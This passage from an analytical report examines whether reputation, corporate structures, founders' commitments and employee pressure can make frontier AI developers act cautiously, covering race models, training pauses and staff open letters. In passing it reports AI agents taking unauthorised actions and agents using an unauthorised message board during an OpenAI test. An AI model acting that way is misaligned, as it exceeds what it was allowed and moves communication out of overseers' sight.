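If reputation worked as Klein and Leffler describe, rivals would have offered themselves as the safer choice. Anthropic had the most obvious opportunity, given its reputation for caution. But Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others had had similar, though less severe, incidents. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to them. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

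Other companies worried about what governments might do next, and within a week of OpenAI's disclosure many had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Dozens of companies then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build free tools for defending against cyberattacks, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The alliance may improve security, but it doesn't address how its members test their own models.

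If AI companies share a reputation, each has less reason to prevent its own accidents than if it bore the whole loss, but it also has a reason to watch the others. Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would cost each of them $50 billion in lost business and new restrictions. The developer that caused it would bear only a fifth of the industry's $250 billion loss. But if each developer has a 1% chance of such an accident every year, each also faces an expected loss of $2 billion a year from accidents at its four rivals, which would justify a good deal of inspection.

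### Two industries that tried to police themselves

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, the public hardly distinguished one American nuclear reactor from another, so a second accident anywhere could have closed them all. Joseph Rees describes the industry's response in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Within the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sent teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect every plant. The institute graded the plants and announced the grades to the assembled chief executives, so those with the worst plants heard their results in front of their peers.

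The institute also had outside help. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and the operators' shared insurance pool gave them a financial stake in one another's safety. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years before the Commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, the institute pressed the company's directors for changes, and the top executives left. Peer pressure had achieved little there until the regulator acted. Plants became more reliable in the decade after Three Mile Island, but federal rules tightened over the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the institute.

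Chemical companies had a similar problem after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to accept codes of conduct. For years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tracked toxic emissions from about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size and line of business. Members of the programme improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. A heavily polluting firm could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expense to others. The association later began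 to require outside certification, which suggests it recognised this weakness.

| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company's safety | Inspectors from a joint institute | Mainly the company itself | An outside auditor or evaluator, under a voluntary accord |
| Who learns the result | Other chief executives | Few outsiders | A committee of the company's directors |
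| What a poor result can lead to | Pressure from peers, backed by a regulator that can close the plant | Very little | No set penalty |
| Do members compete for customers? | Hardly, since most were local monopolies | Yes | Yes, intensely |

Frontier developers, like the nuclear operators, stand to lose a lot from one another's accidents. There are few of them, and governments treated one company's hacking incident as a reason to investigate the whole technology. But their arrangements for policing one another are much closer to Responsible Care. No joint body can inspect a developer against its will or ask a regulator to stop its training runs.

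Copying the nuclear institute would be difficult. An operator in Ohio lost nothing by showing its methods to one in Georgia, because they sold electricity to different people, but an AI developer's training methods are what its rivals would most like to see. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Neutral evaluators could partly get around these problems by seeing every company's secrets without passing them on, and could still tell all the chief executives how each company scored.

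## Founders' missions and the corporate structures meant to protect them

Several founders of the leading AI developers were motivated by fear of the technology as well as by money. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his greatest worry for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around 2020, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. One of them, Dario Amodei, writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and had asked himself whether to work in the field at all.

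People like this might act differently from the firms in the economic models. The dam's owners refused to strengthen it because most of the benefit would have gone to the town. An owner who cared about the town's losses as much as the factory's would have paid to strengthen it. If such people run the frontier developers, and nobody can remove them for being careful, they can resist most of the pressures described in the case against private firms.

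### The race to the top

The "race to the top" is Amodei's theory of how one careful company could make the whole industry safer. In his September essay, he describes the aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers start to compete on safety. He doesn't mean a race to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

The November essay gives three reasons why rivals would follow. They can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, they may have to match its practices to attract staff, and its published risk analyses help the public judge every developer. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

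This reduces catastrophic risk only if the careful company stays near the front, which Anthropic has done, and rivals copy the practices that matter most. So far, rivals have copied the form of Anthropic's safety framework more readily than its substance. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them, which would mislead rivals about what matters.

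The gains must also outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. Amodei acknowledges the tension and says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

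As a rough guide, going from two labs to three in Gan's race model raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If Anthropic were the third lab, its example would have to make development at all three about 46% less hazardous to bring the risk back to 53%, and more than that if the labs responded to safer methods by speeding up. But without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, or its investors might have funded a careless third lab. If a third lab was coming anyway, even a small improvement counts in Anthropic's favour.

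### DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's charity

Good intentions protect the public only while the people who have them stay in charge and don't change their minds. All three companies tried to guard against both risks.

DeepMind's mission had the weakest protection. Its founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014, but Google never named the members. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. As the owner, Google could replace DeepMind's managers even if an ethics board objected.

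OpenAI started as a charity, with no shareholders to satisfy. In its 2018 charter, it also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that would gladly see its rival win has an enmity of zero and no reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals share its values and how close they are to AGI. By late 2026, it was still competing with Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution and some of the most capable models in the world.

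The charity's position weakened as OpenAI needed more money. The for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019 capped investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times what they put in. The charity's board still had the power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but he returned after most of the staff threatened to leave.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control, and the attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead that October.

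The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can order precautions, including a halt to a release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

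These conditions are unusually strong on paper. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The terms required only two Foundation directors to be off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The safety committee also depends on what employees tell it. The committee already had these powers in May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and the company let the test continue.

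The attorneys general could also relax the terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them to.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is weak by itself because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, which excludes the victims of an AI accident.

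Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as five people with no financial interest in the company, whose power over the board would grow until they chose a majority of its members. Four of the five seats are now filled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

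For years, outsiders couldn't tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, for all the public knew, stockholders could take away the trustees' powers for doing anything stockholders disliked. Even if stockholders never used that power, the threat could deter trustees from acting against their wishes. As late as June 2026, Fortune described a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors.

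The October filing gives the founders a much larger role. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic sells. If the founders can't agree, their share is voted the same way as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's power has no end date.

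| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Who can remove most of them | The Foundation | The trust |
| Who could change the arrangement | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general, who could object | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz |

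The founders' share keeps investors from replacing careful founders, and the trust is supposed to check the founders if they stop being careful. Trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), but the directors they choose could dismiss Amodei. Employees other than the founders will get their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that these employees and the founders can together overrule the trust, a board that dismissed Amodei might face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, except that the staff would have formal votes. So the structure protects Anthropic's mission quite well from investors, but rather poorly if the founders' own commitment to it changes.

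Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, which would be worth about $21 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. After the gifts, each would keep about $4 billion and the same say over the controlling vote. The pledge should weaken the profit motive somewhat, although founders who plan to give their money to good causes still have a reason to want more of it.

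### Restraint that cost money

In 2026 Anthropic slowed itself down several times at some expense. After reporting two incidents in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5, the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

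In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. It had begun working with them by the end of November. The arrangement probably costs little in wages, but it exposes the company's most valuable secrets to people it doesn't employ.

The November essay went further. The six-week delay moved the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas reports that the staff Anthropic reassigned to safety projects came from the teams that advance the frontier. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models while it improved its filters against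 misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a sham. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

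### How much time the delays buy

Even a genuine six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's median estimate is two to three days, because research continues during the delay with help from existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait should achieve more if Anthropic continues it, because it applies to every new frontier model. It limits recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

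| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later (Lifland) |
| Wait of 14 days for every frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later (Lifland) |
| Wait of 60–90 days for every frontier model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later, respectively (Lifland) |

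In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They note that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, because they come from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. The group also has strong views on the matter and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). But it hasn't dismissed everything Anthropic did, and Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

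In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even his proposed legal minimum of 60 days would add only about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. In Gan's baseline, two or three days of delay at racing speed would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe by only about 0.2 percentage points, even if every developer waited.

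The estimates in the table measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, so they leave out some of the benefit. Better security could prevent theft of the next model, and better alignment could make that model less likely to misbehave, even if it arrived on the original date. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may therefore have done more good than the delay.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its own essay within hours. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than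 people AI can get*).

In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) concludes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes. Reece also seems to want Anthropic to disclose each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. That would help outsiders compare the companies' progress, but in several of the race models, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

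The two essays could be an example of the race to the top, with each company trying to look more responsible than the other, but imitation of Anthropic can't explain OpenAI's most costly restraint. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September. When Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause, Nolan called it the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause. If either company was copying the other, Anthropic may have been following OpenAI. Both companies had also just had alarming incidents, which would have been reason enough to stop.

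### Shareholders, suppliers and the plan to grow

Founders with a controlling vote can ignore shareholders who want faster growth. This doesn't seem to bother investors much. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that shares of technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

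However many votes founders hold, their company still has to pay its suppliers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Spread equally over ten years, the company's $895 billion of spending commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. The founders could afford a six-week delay in late 2026, but a delay of a year or two might leave them unable to pay.

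Anthropic's business plan supports the same conclusion, because it depends on using AI to improve AI, which the 14-day wait is meant to slow. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may understate how much the founders would sacrifice. But if the founders expected to sacrifice a lot, new shareholders would have good reason to want to know.

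### When belief in one's own care becomes a reason to race

Founders may also be poor judges of their own caution. The Next Web describes the paradox that the people best qualified to warn about advanced AI also stand to make trillions from building it. Their warnings can still be sincere, and a founder with $21 billion at stake can honestly conclude that the world is safer with the company in the lead, but that founder also has a strong financial incentive to reach that conclusion.

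The conclusion that Anthropic should stay in the race can also be correct. Another comment on StanislavKrym's post gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of leading, staying in the race gives about a 67% chance of a good outcome (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%), compared with 60% if it drops out.

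But the calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whoever leads, that chance is only 57% if Anthropic stays in, and it should drop out. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If a good outcome is only 5 points more likely when Anthropic leads, rather than 20, staying in helps only if its presence lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than about 2 points.

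A more confident founder will accept more danger. One who gave AI a 99% chance of going well under their company's control would stay in the race even if doing so lowered everyone's chances of a good outcome by nearly 13 percentage points. This founder might keep racing at a loss, whereas an ordinary profit-seeker would quit once racing became unprofitable. Tan's "saviour premium" has the same effect on a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival.

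The industry's history suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Each of these companies began partly as a safer alternative to existing ones, and each added a competitor to the race.

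## Employees and the competition for safety-minded researchers

Founders cannot train a frontier model alone. If enough researchers refused to work on a model they thought reckless, the company would have to change its plans or find replacements. Employees also know things that customers and courts do not, such as which tests the company skipped, and they often know them well before a release.

### What a threat to quit is worth

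Few people know how to train the most capable models, and those who do can usually change employers quickly. California, where the leading American developers are concentrated, voids almost all non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave. On July 27, 2026, Lilian Weng announced her departure from Thinking Machines, the AI start-up she had co-founded. Two days later, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), news broke that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself. Researchers elsewhere can be less free. Fortune (2025) reports that some developers use strict non-competes to keep their staff. English courts will enforce reasonable ones, which matters for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

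Suppose 200 researchers would quit over the early release of a model, and each would cost $3 million to replace in recruiters' fees, signing bonuses and lost work. Losing them would cost the developer $600 million, so a profit-seeking developer would give in to their threat if it expected to gain less than that from releasing early. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion a month, so $600 million is a little over three days' revenue. A threat of this size might win more testing or a better filter, but probably not a long delay.

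The replacement cost leaves out the time the developer would lose. If the 200 were a tenth of its researchers, and research went a tenth slower for a year without them, the developer would fall about five weeks behind its rivals. In Gan's race model, each month behind costs a lab about 2.5% of its value by reducing its odds of winning. Five weeks would therefore cost a $1 trillion developer about $30 billion, or fifty times the replacement cost. This dollar figure is uncertain because Gan chose the strength of competition to fit an assumed racing speed. But however strong competition is, these researchers couldn't force a delay of much more than five weeks, because a longer delay would cost the developer more than losing them would.

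If departing employees all joined the same rival, that rival would speed up as well. Competition therefore makes developers both less careful and more afraid of losing staff.

### Lower pay from a trusted employer

A developer with a good reputation might also be able to pay lower salaries. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing their postdoctoral training. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so Stern compared the offers each biologist had received rather than comparing salaries between people. He found that employers who let their scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less. Publishing helps a scientist's own career, though, so the result doesn't show that researchers would give up pay to protect strangers.

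*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested social purpose more directly with two randomised experiments in online job markets. In one, 434 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk named the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute task. Workers who had first read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference, about 12%, was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect ratings, who gave up most of the extra pay that such workers otherwise demanded.

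In the other experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on the freelance site Elance. Among the 79 applicants, those who had read nothing about the company's values bid $131 on average, while those who had read that it wanted to be socially responsible bid $73, or 44% less. Leaving out the most extreme bids and adjusting for differences between the applicants reduced the gap to about $33.

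These were small jobs, and a researcher choosing between two offers worth millions may think differently. Burbano also found that workers asked for less when they took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well, so some of the discount may reflect trust rather than generosity. The biggest problem for defenders of private firms is that the Elance applicants were responding to a few lines about good intentions, with no evidence that the company had done anything good. A developer might get a similar discount by sounding careful, at least until its new staff saw how it behaved.

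If a developer had 2,000 researchers who would normally earn $1 million a year each, and its reputation let it pay them 12% less, it would save $240 million a year. That would pay for a good deal of testing, but it is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, so the saving wouldn't make up for the loss of many customers.

### Recruits who tell rivals why they said no

Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on recruits telling the companies they reject which responsible practice led them to choose a competitor. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many because of such a practice, and that others underestimate the effect because it is often implicit and decentralised. But he calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check which practices spread this way.

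A rival's response should depend on what the practice costs. If the rival loses 20 recruits a year by not adopting it, and each is worth $3 million, adopting it pays as long as it costs less than $60 million a year. Publishing more safety research could easily cost less than that, but holding back a finished model for a month would not. Recruits also have to hear about a practice before it can influence them, and a company's internal monitoring is much less visible than its published research.

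Anthropic has done well at attracting and keeping employees. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracked moves between technology companies, and Fortune (2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki, which collects data on technical talent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
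| Research and advanced-engineering hires for each departure (Fortune) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that Anthropic kept its people even though Amodei wouldn't match the huge salaries Meta was offering.

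This is consistent with people accepting less to work for a company they trust, but other explanations fit too. SignalFire expected some of the movement because Anthropic was the "hot new startup". Anthropic's shares were also a good reason to join and stay. The ratio of hires to departures mostly measures growth. A company that doubles its staff in a year while losing 5% makes 21 hires for each departure, and one that grows by 10% with the same losses makes only 3. DeepMind also retained its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, without having the same reputation for caution. The figures show that researchers can move and that developers have to compete for them, but not how many moved because of safety.

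### The revolt at OpenAI in 2023

The most powerful staff action in the industry so far supported a chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

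At $3 million each, replacing the 700 OpenAI employees who threatened to leave would have cost $2.1 billion. In practice, there would have been no company left to hire replacements, so the threat put almost all of OpenAI's value at risk.

The staff backed Altman for reasons other than opposition to safety. The board had told them very little, and the law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the board hadn't dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that employees believed OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned. Many also had a lot of money at stake, because the company was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

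The revolt showed that staff can defeat a board by threatening to quit. The threat worked because nearly all of them wanted the same thing and another employer was ready to hire them together. A researcher who objects to a release would usually have colleagues who disagree with them and no company offering to hire the whole group.

### Silence agreements and a right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign. He said the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth.

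Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and that summer it said the people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they mainly cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks involve no lawbreaking. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and to support open criticism. Their most ambitious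 request was that companies not punish people who disclose confidential information publicly after other channels have failed.

The companies largely conceded on non-disparagement, where keeping the old terms would have brought more bad publicity and they lost almost nothing by dropping them. They did not give employees a general right to publish confidential safety information. The letter probably influenced legislators more than it influenced the companies, since California's later frontier AI law protects some of the people the letter described.

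### What resignations achieved

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

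Less than two weeks after Leike's departure, the company announced a board safety committee. Altman was a member but left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay releases. The resignations may well have contributed to these changes, although the row over silence agreements was going on at the same time.

The departures didn't save the team, and they left OpenAI with fewer people to argue for the team's work. Kokotajlo estimated that summer that around half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI had gone. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later moved to Thinking Machines. Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions.

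A safety-minded researcher's resignation warns the public, but it also removes someone from the company who might have objected next time. If the company can do without the researcher's work, as OpenAI apparently could with superalignment, the resignation may even make the company's plans easier to carry out.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that progress, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing it.

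On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The site soon showed 1,171 signatories, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that agreement among so many staff from different companies was "striking".

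The letter is useful evidence for the case against private firms because people who build these systems, including some who run the companies, signed a statement that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. The claim is also convenient for developers because it shifts responsibility to the government. Schulman partly answered this objection in a comment on the site, saying he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

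The letter isn't much evidence that employees can discipline their employers. The signatories asked the companies for nothing and threatened nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Replacing Anthropic's signatories alone would have cost about $1.6 billion at $3 million each, but none of them had offered to leave.

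The open letter doesn't call for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants much stronger action, complained that it plays down the danger. He wrote that if bridge engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because fewer people would have signed a stronger one. Some signatories' own views went further than the text. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

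The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of the hacking incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that the White House met the leading developers the following week to discuss rules for frontier models, but the letter mentions government work on monitoring new models that had already begun. Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his September essay. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but the September accord with the developers included no speed limit. The letter clearly made it respectable for people inside the industry to talk about slowing down. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) had reported that employees had joined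 other public campaigns on AI policy.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement kept to both limits.

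Google's staff had won a clearer victory in 2018, when about 4,000 of them protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Giving up the contract cost Google only a tiny share of its revenue. The company dropped the promise in February 2025.

### When cautious people gather in one company

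By the evening of July 28, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made these rough estimates by counting the names on the site and taking staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic's employees may have signed more readily because their chief executive had. Still, the threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that people who worry about the pace of AI are unevenly spread across the companies, as one would expect after years of employees moving from OpenAI to Anthropic.

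The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the members who would have complained most effectively.

Suppose a developer with *n* cautious researchers has a yearly chance of causing a catastrophe of

*2% ÷ (1 + n/200)*,

so that the first few reduce the danger most. If three developers have 200 each, each has a 1% chance, and the three together add up to 3%. If 100 people then leave each of two developers for the third, its chance falls to 0.7%, but the chance at each of the others rises to 1.3%. The total goes up to 3.3%, although nobody has become less careful and the third company looks better than ever.

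The result reverses if most of the danger comes from the single most advanced model and the careful company is the one building it. In that case, the moves reduce that danger from 1% to 0.7%. Researchers may also get more done together, and if they publish their methods, the companies they left can use them. The moves do more harm when safety depends on somebody being present, for instance to notice that agents are using an unauthorised message board and insist on stopping the test.

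Gathering safety-minded researchers in one company doesn't guarantee internal debate. Somebody who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, so the company mostly hires people who already accept that it should stay near the front. As it grows, it also attracts people with other motives. According to 新智元, Amodei warned his staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money and not the mission.

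Developers also hire people who might otherwise judge them from outside. Dean Ball, who proposed the plan for private governance with protection from lawsuits, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July letter. Jones, the economist who estimated what reducing extinction risk is worth, joined Anthropic's research institute in June while on leave from Stanford. This matters even if neither changes his mind, because an employee has to be more careful than a professor about what he says about the company.

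### Shares, visas and secrets

Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, which often vest over several years. A researcher due to receive $10 million in shares over the next two years would give them up by quitting, unless another developer made up the loss, and that developer might be no more careful. Staying and pressing for caution can also be expensive. If a delay lowered the company's value by 3%, the researcher would lose $300,000. Shares give employees a stake in the company's long-term survival, but also much the same interest in growth as investors have.

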